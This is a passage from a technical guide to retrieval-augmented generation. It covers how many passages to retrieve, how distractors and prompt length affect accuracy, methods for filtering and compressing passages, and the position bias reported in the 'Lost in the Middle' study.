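Reranking can save time for a system that searches repeatedly. With 20 candidates reranked per search, gpt-oss-120b at medium reasoning effort answered 54.0% of questions correctly and took 16 seconds per question on average. At high effort without reranking, it answered 51.2% correctly and took 185 seconds. The times depend on the hardware and on how many questions run at once, and Sharifymoghaddam and Lin ran each configuration only once, but these factors probably don't account for an elevenfold difference.

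## Choosing how many passages to supply

After the reranker has ordered the passages, the builder has to decide how many of them to put in the prompt. A greater retrieval depth makes it more likely that the prompt contains the answer, but it also adds distractors. Accuracy at depth $k$ is

$$\text{accuracy}(k) = R(k)\,a(k) + \big(1 - R(k)\big)\,b(k)$$

where $R(k)$ is recall at $k$, $a(k)$ is accuracy on the questions whose answer is in the prompt, and $b(k)$ is accuracy on the rest, which the model can get right only from parametric knowledge or by luck. Suppose a builder measures these values:

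| Depth $k$ | $R$ | $a$ | $b$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.675 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.705 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.683 |

Ten passages give the best accuracy, although fifty contain the answer much more often. The reason is clearer if the change from one depth to a greater one is split into three parts, with a prime marking the values at the greater depth:

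$$\Delta = (R'-R)(a'-b') \;-\; R\,(a-a') \;-\; (1-R)(b-b')$$

Going from 10 to 50 passages lowers the overall score by 2.20 points. The 12% of questions whose answer is newly in the prompt add 8.04 points, but extra distractors take away 9.36 points on the 78% whose answer was already there. The remaining questions, whose answer is still missing, account for a further loss of 0.88 points.

A fall in $a$ is not always due to distraction. A question whose answer first appears at rank 30 is probably harder than one whose answer appears at rank 1, and it enters the average only once the depth reaches 30. To measure distraction, the builder should compute $a$ at every depth on the same questions, those whose answers appear within the smallest depth.

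### Questions that need several facts

For questions that need several facts, $R$ should count only those for which the prompt contains every needed fact. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, measured the difference this makes on MultiHop-RAG, whose questions need two to four facts. The first ten passages, of 256 tokens each, contained at least one needed fact for 82% of questions but all of them for only 19%.

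At that depth, GPT-5 answered 60% of questions correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 48% and Gemini 3 Flash 44%. All three figures are well above 19%, so the models must have answered many questions from partial evidence, from passages that the annotators had not marked, or by guessing. The same models scored 86%, 82% and 78% when the prompt instead held every needed article plus 20 others, which made it only slightly longer than the prompt with 200 retrieved passages. This comparison used only 50 questions, but three open models tested on 200 questions also showed gaps, of 13 to 36 points.

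Some facts rank so low that retrieving them would take an impractical number of passages. Another of the tests by Banerjee and colleagues includes the question "Which character cannot eat Brandade?" The text says that one character is vegan, and the reader has to know that the dish contains fish. The line about the vegan hardly resembles the question. In a text a million characters long, the search had to return 920 lines to be sure of including both lines that such questions depend on.

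### A peak in 2024 and a later rise

The best-known evidence that accuracy peaks as passages are added comes from Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*. They tested four models, from Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro, on Natural Questions with increasing numbers of passages. Accuracy rose at first and then leveled off or dropped sharply with the embedding retriever e5, but with BM25 it mostly kept rising or slipped only a little. Results on PopQA, a second set of factual questions, showed the same pattern.

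The formula suggests one reason for the difference. The first 40 passages contained the answer for 90% of questions with e5 and 73% with BM25, so e5 had little recall left to gain and any fall in $a$ lowered total accuracy. Jin and colleagues found a second reason by putting one gold passage in every prompt, which fixes $R$ at 1, and adding wrong passages from different retrievers. Accuracy generally fell as they added more, and fell further with wrong passages from e5 than from BM25. Random passages did little harm to Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy, but retrieved ones lowered it. Amiraz and colleagues likewise found that higher-ranked wrong passages distract more.

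However, in a revised version of their study with newer models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Cao and colleagues found that supplying more passages, up to 100, usually helped.

Better models probably explain part of the change. *U-NIAH* (Xiong, Gao and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which commercial models kept improving up to about 64 passages while open models peaked and declined. In *RAG-QA Arena* (2024), going from 5 to 10 passages helped two GPT-4 models more than the open model Mixtral 8x22B. But model strength can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 1.5 Pro also stopped improving when Jin and colleagues used e5. Reasoning before answering, as many newer models do, also seems to matter. When Cao and colleagues turned reasoning off or to its minimum, the Qwen and GPT models became noticeably less robust, even on Natural Questions.

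The two studies also averaged over different questions and searches, with Cao and colleagues including multi-fact questions and BM25 searches. In both cases, recall keeps rising up to a larger number of passages, so the peak comes later or disappears.

Although the average score rises with more passages, the models lose some answers that they got right with fewer. Without these losses, GPT-5 would have scored 8 points higher and Qwen3 4B 15 points higher. Both figures are somewhat too high, because the calculation also keeps the best result from several passage orders.

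### Competition, number of documents and length

Moving from 10 passages to 50 adds near misses and separate documents, and makes the prompt longer. The builder needs to know which of these changes hurts performance, because a better reranker reduces competition from near misses but doesn't shorten the prompt.

Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, held both the number and the length of passages constant. Each prompt had 20 excerpts of 50 words, one of which contained the answer. In one version the other 19 were the highest-ranked wrong results from BM25. In the other, low-ranked excerpts replaced 15 of those 19. These are the shares of replies that matched the reference answer exactly:

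| Prompt | Phi-2 | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Gold excerpt alone | 52.5% | 51.5% |
| Gold excerpt and 19 high-ranked distractors | 24.5% | 22.0% |
| Gold excerpt, 4 high-ranked and 15 low-ranked distractors | 30.5% | 26.5% |

The replacement recovered 6.0 of the 28.0 points that Phi-2 had lost and 4.5 of the 29.5 that Qwen had lost, although Qwen's gain could be due to chance. On F1, both models recovered about 23% of the loss. Competition from distractors therefore hurts performance even when length is held fixed, and these figures understate the harm because four strong distractors stayed in the prompt.

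Length does not explain all of the remaining loss. The prompts had only about 1,500 tokens, and part of the loss came from the form of the replies. With 19 strong distractors, Phi-2's reply contained the correct answer 70% of the time, far more often than it matched exactly. The result also depends on how the builder splits the text. With 80-word excerpts, replacing the distractors did not improve Qwen's exact matches.

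Luo and colleagues made a similar comparison with newer models and whole documents. Adding four random documents roughly tripled the median prompt length, from 116,000 characters to 362,000, but lowered gpt-5-mini's score only a little. Two documents on the question's subject lowered its score by 3.0 points more than two random ones did, and the difference was slightly larger with four. The difference was statistically significant over both sizes combined, though the documents on the subject were also slightly longer, which may account for a little of it. For gemini-3.5-flash and grok-4.3, the sign of the difference changed between two documents and four, so the effect of competition is clear only for gpt-5-mini.

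In *More Documents, Same Length*, Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025) varied the number of documents while keeping the total length the same. They used MuSiQue questions, which each come with 20 Wikipedia paragraphs, of which two to four support the answer and the rest are distractors. They removed distractors in stages and lengthened the remaining paragraphs with text from the same Wikipedia pages. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 scored 5% to 10% higher with fewer documents, while Qwen2 scored about the same throughout.

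The cause may still be competition. Each paragraph that Levy and colleagues removed was a search result for the question, and the text that replaced it may have been less likely to mislead the models. When the researchers used random paragraphs as distractors, the larger models did better with more documents. If handling many documents were difficult in itself, adding random ones should also have lowered scores.

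A longer prompt can lower accuracy by itself, at least for small models. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put the evidence at the start of the prompt, the question at the end and filler between them. With 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite the evidence and question word for word in 970 of 1,000 exam problems, but its accuracy on those problems fell by 24.2%.

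Du and colleagues then masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it. The only remaining difference from the short prompt was the distance between the evidence and the question. Llama still lost 15.9 points on the exam problems with 7,500 masked tokens and 21.1 points with 30,000. The researchers' explanation is that a model encodes how far apart tokens are, and its training contained few examples with such large distances.

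A 100-word passage has about 130 tokens, so 7,500 tokens is nearly 60 passages and 30,000 is about 230. With 10 passages, length should matter little. Even with many more, it may not matter much for stronger models. With 30,000 blank spaces as filler, GPT-4o lost 1.0 point on the exam problems and 7.0 on school arithmetic, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 on arithmetic. Claude's published loss on the exam problems is 67.6 points, but the table lists identical results for Claude on two unrelated tasks, which suggests an error.

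Competition is therefore the more likely cause of a decline when current models read a few dozen short passages. With a small open model, or with hundreds of passages, length probably also contributes.

### Supplying whole documents

If a long prompt does so little harm, a builder with a small collection might supply everything instead of choosing $k$. *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (2026) compares this approach with retrieval on 162 questions. The larger of its two models answered 75.9% correctly with the whole document in the prompt, 67.3% with embedding search and 62.4% with keyword search. The order of the three methods was the same for the smaller model.

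Whether supplying the full text works better than retrieval depends on whether the model can handle that much text. *SagaScale* (2026), a benchmark of questions about full-length novels, found that GPT-4.1 and the Gemini 2.5 models did better with long inputs than any tested model did with repeated searches. Most of them still became less accurate as the input grew longer, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro held steady. Claude Sonnet 4, which accepts up to 200,000 tokens, scored 10.8% with the long input and 47.6% with simple retrieval. It often failed to follow the answer format in long prompts, so formatting errors may explain some of the gap.

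Xiong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, with retrieval beating the full text in 82.6% of comparisons. Retrieval helped their smaller models most. Their basic test also placed the needed facts in unrelated text, where a retriever can easily find them. The Brandade question instead favors a model that reads everything.

Longer prompts also cost more. In the MultiHop-RAG comparison, the prompt with all the needed articles had about 25 times as many tokens as ten retrieved passages. An operator pays for those tokens with every question unless the provider stores and reuses the processed text.

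### Choosing k for each question

A question about one date needs less text than a comparison of four companies, so a fixed depth is bound to be wrong for some questions. Iratni, Boughanem and Dkaki (2025), in *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, trained a small classifier to predict from the wording alone whether a question needs two, three or four facts. The system then supplied that many passages. They compared this with always supplying five, using the same reranker:

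| Method | MuSiQue, exact match | MultiHop-RAG, exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Always five passages | 17.7% | 60.1% |
| Predicted number of passages | 16.2% | 61.9% |
| Language model selects the predicted number | 19.9% | 62.5% |
| Language model also decides the number | 17.1% | not tested |

On MuSiQue, the predicted depth did worse than a fixed five passages. Better predictions would not have solved this. In a separate test with embedding search, supplying exactly one passage per required fact gave 12.8%, compared with 14.1% for five passages. If a question needs two facts, this method supplies only two passages, so a single distractor in the first two results pushes out a needed fact. The number of required facts is therefore only a lower limit on $k$, which also has to allow for the retriever's mistakes.

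Predicting the number of passages became useful once a language model chose them from a longer list of candidates. When that model also decided the number, the score fell by 2.8 points. The answering model was Flan-T5-XL, which is small and several generations old, and a current model might gain less from having fewer distractors.

Iratni and colleagues also describe three other approaches. Adaptive-k sets the number of passages from the pattern of similarity scores, for instance by stopping where they drop sharply. It needs no training, but near misses score almost as high as gold passages, so a sharp drop may only mark where the on-topic passages end. DynamicRAG trains a reranker to choose the order and number of passages, rewarding it when the answers are good. Adaptive-RAG predicts how complex a question is and chooses between no search, one search and several.

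### Retrieving longer units

The builder can also change what each retrieved unit contains. Jiang, Ma and Chen (2024), in *LongRAG*, grouped related Wikipedia articles into units averaging about 4,000 tokens, which reduced the collection from 22 million units to 600,000. An embedding of so much text is a poor summary of it. They therefore embedded pieces $g'$ of 512 tokens and gave each unit $g$ the score of its best piece:

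$$\text{sim}(q,g) \approx \max_{g' \subseteq g}\; E_Q(q)^{\top}E_C(g')$$

The first result then contained the answer for 71.7% of Natural Questions items, compared with 23.4% when whole units were embedded with a model made for long text.

Longer units do not find more answers per token. One hundred short passages, or about 14,000 tokens, contained the answer for 89.9% of questions, while eight long units contained it for 88.5% and took up 50,000 tokens. The advantage lies in how well the model can use the text. Jiang and colleagues also tested two sets of long documents, and these are the F1 scores:

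| Units supplied | Qasper (scientific papers) | MultiFieldQA (mixed documents) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 passages of 200 tokens | 20.6 | 47.3 |
| 100 passages of 200 tokens | 22.6 | 51.3 |
| 200 passages of 200 tokens | 21.9 | 50.9 |
| 1 whole document | 26.3 | 49.4 |
| 5 whole documents | 23.9 | 57.5 |
| 10 whole documents | 21.6 | 56.8 |

On Qasper, supplying one whole paper of about 5,000 tokens worked better than supplying 100 passages totaling 20,000. A passage from the middle of a paper may mention "our second model" without naming it, while the whole paper shows which model is meant. Too many long units can also lower accuracy. On Natural Questions, accuracy started to fall somewhere between 100 and 200 passages, or between four and eight long units, with prompts of around 30,000 tokens in both cases. This limit was measured with 2024 models on a sample of 200 questions.

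Another option, which uses less text, is to keep short passages and attach the title and abstract of the document they come from. Banerjee and colleagues tested this with three retrieved paragraphs per question on an eleven-paper version of Qasper. Scores rose by 4 to 9 points for four of five current models and fell by 4 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. All five scored higher still with the eleven full papers. The test had only 38 answerable questions, so a 4-point difference is one or two questions, and the results only suggest that the method is worth testing.

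### Setting the depth from a validation set

The procedure starts with a few hundred real questions for which someone has marked the passages that contain the answer. The builder runs the search and reranker once, to a depth of 100, and calculates recall at 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. This takes little compute because it doesn't involve the answering model. The recall figures can also rule out some depths early, since extra passages that barely raise recall usually do little to improve the answers.

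The builder then runs the answering model at the remaining depths, counts correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and records whether each prompt contained everything needed. From these records, the builder can calculate $a$ and $b$ at each depth and see whether extra passages are turning abstentions into wrong answers. If wrong answers are harmful, the builder can score each one −1 and each abstention 0, and choose the depth with the best total.

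Small differences between depths are often noise. On 400 questions, the accuracies of 0.705 and 0.683 in the invented example would differ by only nine correct answers. Suppose 30 questions were answered correctly only at the smaller depth and 21 only at the larger. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. When two depths are this close, the smaller one is the sensible choice because it is cheaper and faster.

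If $a$ falls steeply with depth, the builder can repeat the test by Repantis and colleagues, replacing the extra passages with low-ranked ones of the same length. If accuracy clearly recovers, near misses are the problem, and better reranking or filtering should allow a greater depth. If accuracy stays low, the prompt is probably too long for the model, and shorter or fewer passages are the better remedy.

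The builder should confirm the chosen depth on questions not used to choose it, since the best of five results is partly due to luck. A new retriever, passage length or answering model changes $R$, $a$ or $b$, which may change the best depth.

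## Filtering and compressing passages before the model reads them

A fixed retrieval depth puts the same number of passages into every prompt, however few of them are useful. A filter can instead use a passage's content to drop it, keep only some of its sentences or shorten it in another way. The answering model then works from what is left, but the filter may discard the answer along with the distractors.

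### The break-even point

Suppose every prompt contains one gold passage and several distractors, and the model answers 80% of questions correctly. Without the gold passage, it would answer 15% correctly. A filter removes 80% of the distractors but also 10% of the gold passages.

Let $a$ be accuracy with the gold passage, $b$ accuracy without it, and $D$ the accuracy that the distractors cost. If removing a share $d$ of the distractors recovers the same share of $D$, and the filter loses a share $g$ of gold passages, accuracy changes by

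$$\Delta = (1-g)\,d\,D \;-\; g\,(a-b)$$

The filter breaks even when the two terms are equal:

$$D^{*} = \frac{g\,(a-b)}{(1-g)\,d} = \frac{0.10 \times 0.65}{0.90 \times 0.80} = 0.090$$

This filter therefore helps only if the distractors reduce accuracy by more than 9 points. It produces a net gain of 4.3 points when they reduce accuracy by 15 points, and a net loss of 2.9 when they reduce it by 5. In the tests by Amiraz and colleagues, a hard distractor reduced accuracy by more than 9 points for the 3B models and by less for Llama 3.3 70B, so the same filter could help a small model and hurt a large one.

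The result depends on how the harm is spread over the distractors. Gao and colleagues found that in very long prompts the first tenth of the distractors caused most of the harm. If removing 80% of them recovers only 30% of the loss, the loss at which filtering breaks even rises to 24 points. The model has only 20 points left to gain, so filtering can't produce a net improvement.

The break-even threshold also depends on the number of gold passages and whether the question needs all of them. If two passages each contain the answer and the filter makes independent mistakes, it loses both only 1% of the time, and the threshold drops to 0.8 points. If the question needs two facts from different passages, the filter loses at least one of them 19% of the time, and the threshold is 19 points.

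The formula leaves out questions for which the search found no gold passage. The filter cannot discard one in those cases, so poor recall makes filtering more attractive.

### Dropping whole passages by an entailment test

Yoran and colleagues tested a filter that checks whether a passage supports the answer. The answering model answers each question twice, once with the passage and once without. A smaller model (BART-Large, with 407 million parameters), trained to judge whether one text follows from another, then reads the passage, the question and the passage-based answer. If it gives at least a 50% probability that the passage entails the answer, the system keeps that answer. Otherwise, it uses the answer generated without the passage. The filter runs after the answering model has read the passage and requires two answers per question.

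These are results for Llama 2 13B on 500 questions per set, or 120 for Bamboogle. 2WikiMQA and Bamboogle need several facts and use F1, while StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions with unstated reasoning steps:

| Questions | No passage | Top result | Top result, filtered | Random passage | Random passage, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 29.6 | 41.0 | 38.4 | 28.2 | 29.6 |
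| 2WikiMQA | 32.0 | 56.0 | 39.9 | 27.0 | 32.0 |
| Bamboogle | 47.4 | 68.0 | 55.9 | 39.5 | 47.4 |
| StrategyQA | 65.6 | 62.1 | 65.6 | 58.4 | 65.6 |

With random passages, the filter brought every score back to its level without retrieval. With the top search result, it lost 16.1 of the 24.0 points that retrieval had added on 2WikiMQA. If every search returned either a passage as useful as these top results or a random one, the filter would raise the overall 2WikiMQA score only when more than 76% were random. On StrategyQA, 96% of the top results got a low entailment probability, so the filter's apparent success there came from practically running the system without retrieval.

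Yoran and colleagues examined cases in which a passage had scored low but had led to a correct answer. In about half, the entailment model was wrong. In at least a third of the others, the passage alone didn't establish the answer, probably because the answering model had combined it with information from its training. A better entailment model would fix only the first kind of case. It would also still give a high score to a false document, since "The second bridge opened in 1932, a year late" entails the answer 1932 even if the date is wrong.

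### Corrective RAG

A system that rejects its search results can also look elsewhere. Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, trained T5-large, a model with 0.77 billion parameters, to grade each passage from −1 to 1. The grades determine what happens next (the cutoffs are those for PopQA):

| Grades | Action |
|---|---|
| At least one passage above 0.59 | Keep the search results and refine them |
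| Every passage below −0.99 | Discard the results and search the web |
| Anything else | Combine the refined results with a web search |

To refine a passage, the system cuts it into strips of a few sentences, grades each strip and drops the poor ones. For a web search, ChatGPT turns the question into keywords, and the system refines the resulting pages in the same way.

On PopQA, accuracy rose from 50.5% to 54.9% with Llama 2 7B, and from 52.8% to 59.8% with a version of that model trained to use retrieved text. Time per question rose from 0.363 to 0.512 seconds, excluding searches. The largest reported gain, from 39.0% to 75.6% on true-or-false health claims, is less convincing because random guessing would score about 50%, so the baseline probably had trouble with the answer format.

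The refinement mattered more than the grading and web search the method is known for. Without refinement, the two models scored 49.8% and 54.2% on PopQA, close to ordinary RAG. Merging or removing any one of the three actions lowered scores by at most 1.7 points, and adding web results to ordinary RAG raised them by 1.0 to 1.7 points.

*Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yalavarthi, 2026) also found a modest effect. With the small model Phi-3-mini, PopQA accuracy rose from 51.4% to 54.4%. Part of the gain may have come from the number of passages available, since the baseline read only the top passage and the corrective version could draw on several. Searching Wikipedia in the uncertain cases raised accuracy on them from 19.3% to 23.0%. That should have added a point to the total, but the reported total with the search is lower,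 at 53.2%, so it is unclear whether the search helped. On science exam questions, accuracy rose from 84.8% to 85.2%, a difference of about five questions.

The grader put 88.3% of those science questions in the uncertain category. Yalavarthi analyzed nine of its judgments and found that it mainly checks whether names in the question recur in the passage. It gave a low grade to a correct passage for "Who directed Titanic?", possibly because its training included few film titles. A grader that matches names would also approve many passages that contain the right names but not the answer. On 40 questions about religion, the grader usually approved the search results, but only 5.0% of the answers were right.

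### Keeping the useful sentences

Sentence selection, which did most of the work in Corrective RAG, began as a method of its own. Wang, Araki and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Filter Context for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, introduced a sentence filter called FILCO. To make training examples, they took questions with known answers and chose the best sentence from the retrieved text. Depending on the task, they looked for a sentence that contained the answer, shared the most words with it, or made it most probable. For the last of these, the score of sentence $t$ is

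$$f(t) = \frac{P(o \mid t, q)}{P(o \mid q)}$$

where $q$ is the question and $o$ the correct answer. If a sentence raises the probability of "1931" from 0.02 to 0.60, it scores 30. A model then learned to write out the chosen sentence from the question and passage, without seeing the answer.

On Natural Questions, FILCO raised exact-match scores over full passages by 4.3 points for FLAN-T5 and 8.6 for Llama 2 7B. On TriviaQA, the gains were 1.1 and 0.2 points. It also shortened prompts by 44% to 64%, and selecting sentences worked better than keeping or dropping whole passages. But FILCO trained on one best sentence per question, which rarely suits questions that need several facts. It also needed a model with billions of parameters to generate that sentence word by word.

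*Provence* (Chirkova, Formal and colleagues, 2025) introduces a filter that avoids both problems. A small model reads the question and one passage together and labels each token as useful or not. The system keeps every sentence in which more than half the tokens are useful, so it can keep all, some or none of the passage. The training labels came from Llama 3 8B, which answered questions from numbered sentences and cited the ones it had used. A cross-encoder reranker also reads the question and passage together, so Chirkova and colleagues trained one model to produce the ranking score and the labels in a single pass. A system that already reranks can therefore filter with almost no extra computation.

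Reading the passage as a whole also preserves sentences that make no sense alone, such as "It opened in 1931" after a sentence about the second bridge. DSLR, which scores each sentence separately, lost 4.1 points on HotpotQA after removing 76% of the text. The combined Provence model removed 82% and lost 1.0 point. Provence still judges one passage at a time, so it may drop a sentence whose importance depends on another passage. It also missed more answers in the first and last sentences, which its training data seldom marked as useful.

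### Summaries and deleted tokens

*RECOMP* (2023) offered two ways to compress passages. Its extractive version embeds each sentence separately and keeps those closest to the question. Its abstractive version writes a short summary, or nothing if the passages don't help. A summary can combine facts from several sentences, but it can also introduce errors, such as attaching a date to the wrong event. The answering model can't check for these errors because it doesn't receive the original text.

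LongLLMLingua deletes individual tokens. It uses Llama 2 7B to measure how much the question changes the predictability of each token, and removes the least affected ones until the text reaches a length fixed in advance. Meeting that length may require deleting useful text. In one example, the question was what goes on the bottom of shepherd's pie, and the text had to be halved. LongLLMLingua deleted the sentence about lining the dish with mashed potato and kept descriptions of other pies.

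Chirkova and colleagues compared these methods using five passages per question. Llama 2 7B wrote the answers and another model judged them:

| Method | Text removed, Natural Questions | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | SyllabusQA | Filtering time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full passages | 0% | 71.8% | 57.0% | 52.9% | – |
| Provence, run separately | 64% | 72.3% | 56.6% | 50.7% | 0.5 s |
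| *RECOMP*, two sentences | 60% | 68.2% | 53.4% | 42.7% | 0.2 s |
| *RECOMP*, summary | 95% | 66.9% | 53.1% | 38.1% | 10.0 s |
| LongLLMLingua, half the text | 48% | 68.5% | 55.6% | 45.1% | 3.9 s |

*RECOMP* reported minimal losses, but its summaries lost 4.9 points on Natural Questions and 14.8 on SyllabusQA, a set of questions about university courses. This is probably because its compressors were trained on particular datasets, while Provence was trained on 370,000 varied web searches. Provence still lost 2.2 points on SyllabusQA, so testing it on one's own documents is still worthwhile.

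Provence shortens the text while keeping accuracy nearly the same. Its half-point gain on Natural Questions is too small to count as an improvement. Removing about half the text made Llama 2 generate answers 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast for single questions and twice as fast in batches of 256. Summarizing the text first is unlikely to save time overall if writing the summary takes ten seconds.

### Gating inside the model

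A filter can also reduce the influence of a token without deleting any text. In ReFilter, a system from Chen, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *ReFilter*, the retrieved passages never enter the prompt. A separate encoder turns each of their tokens into a vector $c_j$, which the system can compute in advance. The answering model reads only the question. At one of its layers, ReFilter takes the state $h$ of the last token and computes a gate between 0 and 1 for each retrieved token:

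$$\gamma_j = \sigma\big(W^{\top}[c_j; h] + w_0\big)$$

where $W$ and $w_0$ are learned and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into that range. It then adds the weighted sum of the tokens to the model's state:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\text{LayerNorm}\Big(\sum_j \mu_j\,\gamma_j\,c_j\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the overall strength, and $\mu_j$ is a learned weight for the token's position, shared across all questions. Training leaves the answering model unchanged and penalizes large gates, so that the gates for irrelevant tokens end up near zero.

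Chen and colleagues tested ReFilter with three passages of up to 256 tokens each. These are average F1 scores on four question sets:

| Model | Ordinary RAG | ReFilter trained on each set | ReFilter trained on general data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26.0 | 27.9 | 25.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 30.3 | 36.9 | 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 18.7 | 25.2 | 21.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 34.3 | 37.1 | 34.2 |

Training ReFilter on each dataset brought clear gains, but the ordinary RAG models had no such training, so some of the gain may come from learning the style of the questions. With general training, two models did better than ordinary RAG and two did slightly worse. The gate may not be the main cause of the gains, since removing it from the 1.5B model's ReFilter lowered the average score by only 0.8 points and raised the HotpotQA score by 3.3 points.

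ReFilter took 280 milliseconds for single questions, compared with 212 for ordinary RAG, but it was faster in batches of 64, at 129 compared with 159. Storing the token vectors took 675 MB. With 768 16-bit numbers per token, that would hold only about 1,700 passages of this length, so a large collection would need far more space, or its passages would have to be encoded on demand, which is slower. ReFilter also needs access to the model's internal states, which hosted models don't provide.

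### Is filtering inherently difficult?

In *Tackling the Inherent Difficulty of Noise Filtering in RAG*, Liu, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that small filters can't solve the problem. Their example is "Alice and Bob are running, Bob is exhausted. How does Bob feel?" "Exhausted" is relevant only because it describes Bob and the question asks how Bob feels. Judging its relevance requires considering at least three words together, but attention compares tokens in pairs, so a model needs several layers to combine them.

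The proof draws on a result about communication. If two people each hold a list of $n$ bits and want to know whether both have a 1 in the same place, they may have to exchange about $n$ bits. Liu and colleagues show that marking relevant tokens can contain this problem. A single attention layer with embedding size $m$, $p$ bits per number and $h$ attention heads then cannot mark every token correctly if, apart from constants,

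$$m\,p\,h \;\lesssim\; \frac{n\,I}{\log\log n}$$

where $n$ is the length of the text and $I$ the information needed about each token. For models with many layers, they rely on a conjecture that size must grow as some power of the text length.

The theorem does not show that practical filters must fail. Practical filters have many layers, and the limit has not been proved for such models. The requirement also grows with the length of the text, but Provence reads one short passage at a time. Finally, the theorem concerns marking every token correctly in the worst case, while a useful filter only has to do better than break even. Provence used a small model and removed more than 60% of the text from most question sets with little loss.

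Their other argument concerns fine-tuning the answering model to ignore noise, and develops one made in *How Much Can RAG Help the Reasoning of LLM?* (2024). Fine-tuning adds an adjustment to each attention score. It has to lower the scores of irrelevant tokens sharply while leaving the balance among relevant ones intact. To keep the relevant weights within a proportion $\epsilon$ of their ideal values, the adjustment can vary among those tokens by no more than about

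$$\ln\frac{1}{1-\epsilon}$$

For $\epsilon = 0.05$, this value is 0.05, while the original scores in Llama 3.1 8B typically span about 6. The argument assumes that the original balance is the best one. It also considers only one attention head. Liu and colleagues accept that one head could ideally filter while another reasons, but they doubt that fine-tuning can achieve this without damaging the model's other abilities.

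Their remedy passes the adjustment $x$ through a function that separates relevant from irrelevant tokens but flattens differences among the relevant ones:

$$g(x) = \begin{cases}\max(\xi\tanh x,\; x) & x \ge 0\\ \min(\xi\tanh x,\; x) & x < 0\end{cases}$$

With $\xi = 5$, adjustments of −0.5 and 0.5 become −2.3 and 2.3, which multiplies the ratio between the two tokens' weights by about 100 instead of 2.7. Adjustments of 2 and 3 become 4.8 and 5.0, so the ratio between those tokens' weights hardly changes. Very large adjustments stay the same.

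Liu and colleagues compared this with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the model. The figures are averages over five question sets, with five retrieved documents per question:

| Model | Untrained | LoRA | LoRA with the new function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.7% | 40.7% | 42.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23.2% | 36.6% | 39.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 31.5% | 44.1% | 45.7% |

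The new function added 1.6 to 2.6 points, which supports the idea behind it. But ordinary LoRA had already added 13 to 16 points, so standard methods can improve results considerably despite the supposed conflict between filtering and reasoning. Some of LoRA's gain probably came from learning the form of the answers, because each model trained on questions from the same datasets used to test it.

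### Filtering for a strong answering model

The largest model tested with any of these filters was Llama 2 70B, which used the entailment test on Natural Questions. Filtering raised its score from 41.4% to 41.8% with the top search result and from 33.6% to 38.2% with a random passage, but lowered it from 38.8% to 36.2% with a low-ranked result. The benefit was clear only for random passages, and a current model needs less help with those than Llama 2 did.

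The break-even formula limits how many gold passages a filter can lose before it hurts a stronger model. Suppose distractors lower such a model's accuracy by 3 points, and losing the gold passage lowers it from 85% to 15%. A filter that removes 80% of the distractors then helps only if it loses fewer than 3.3% of the gold passages. An aggressive relevance cutoff would probably lose more than that.

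Filtering can still help by reducing computation. Provence is the best candidate among these methods when the system already has a reranker, because the filtering adds almost no time and each removed sentence leaves the model less to read. Filtering can also help when searches often miss the answer, provided the system handles an empty prompt sensibly, such as by searching again. Questions that require several facts need a lenient cutoff, because losing any one of those facts can spoil the answer.

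Before turning a filter on, the builder should run it on questions with marked gold passages and count how many of those passages it removes. On 300 questions with one gold passage each, the 3.3% limit allows the filter to remove at most nine, and removing ten would make the answers slightly worse on average.

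## Ordering the passages in the prompt

After choosing and filtering the passages, systems commonly keep them in search order, with the best passage first. Language models can have a position bias, meaning that their answers change when the same passages appear in a different order. Putting the best passages where the model uses them most effectively has brought little benefit with five or ten passages, though it may help with dozens.

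### The U-shaped curve

The best-known measurement comes from Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*. They took 2,655 Natural Questions items and gave each model one gold passage along with 9, 19 or 29 distractors, the highest-ranked search results that lacked the answer. They then moved the gold passage to different places in the list. These are the results with 20 passages:

| Model | No passages | Gold only | Gold 1st | Gold 5th | Gold 10th | Gold 15th | Gold 20th |
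|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1% | 88.3% | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3% | 76.1% | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5% | 81.9% | 53.7% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 56.3% |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0% | 83.4% | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo, the most affected of the four models, lost 22 points when the gold passage moved from first place to tenth, and scored lower than it did with no passages. For Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B, the best and worst positions were only 4.2 and 4.5 points apart. Distractors lowered these two models' scores more than position did. Even with the gold passage in its best position, they scored 16.0 and 25.6 points lower than with the gold passage alone.

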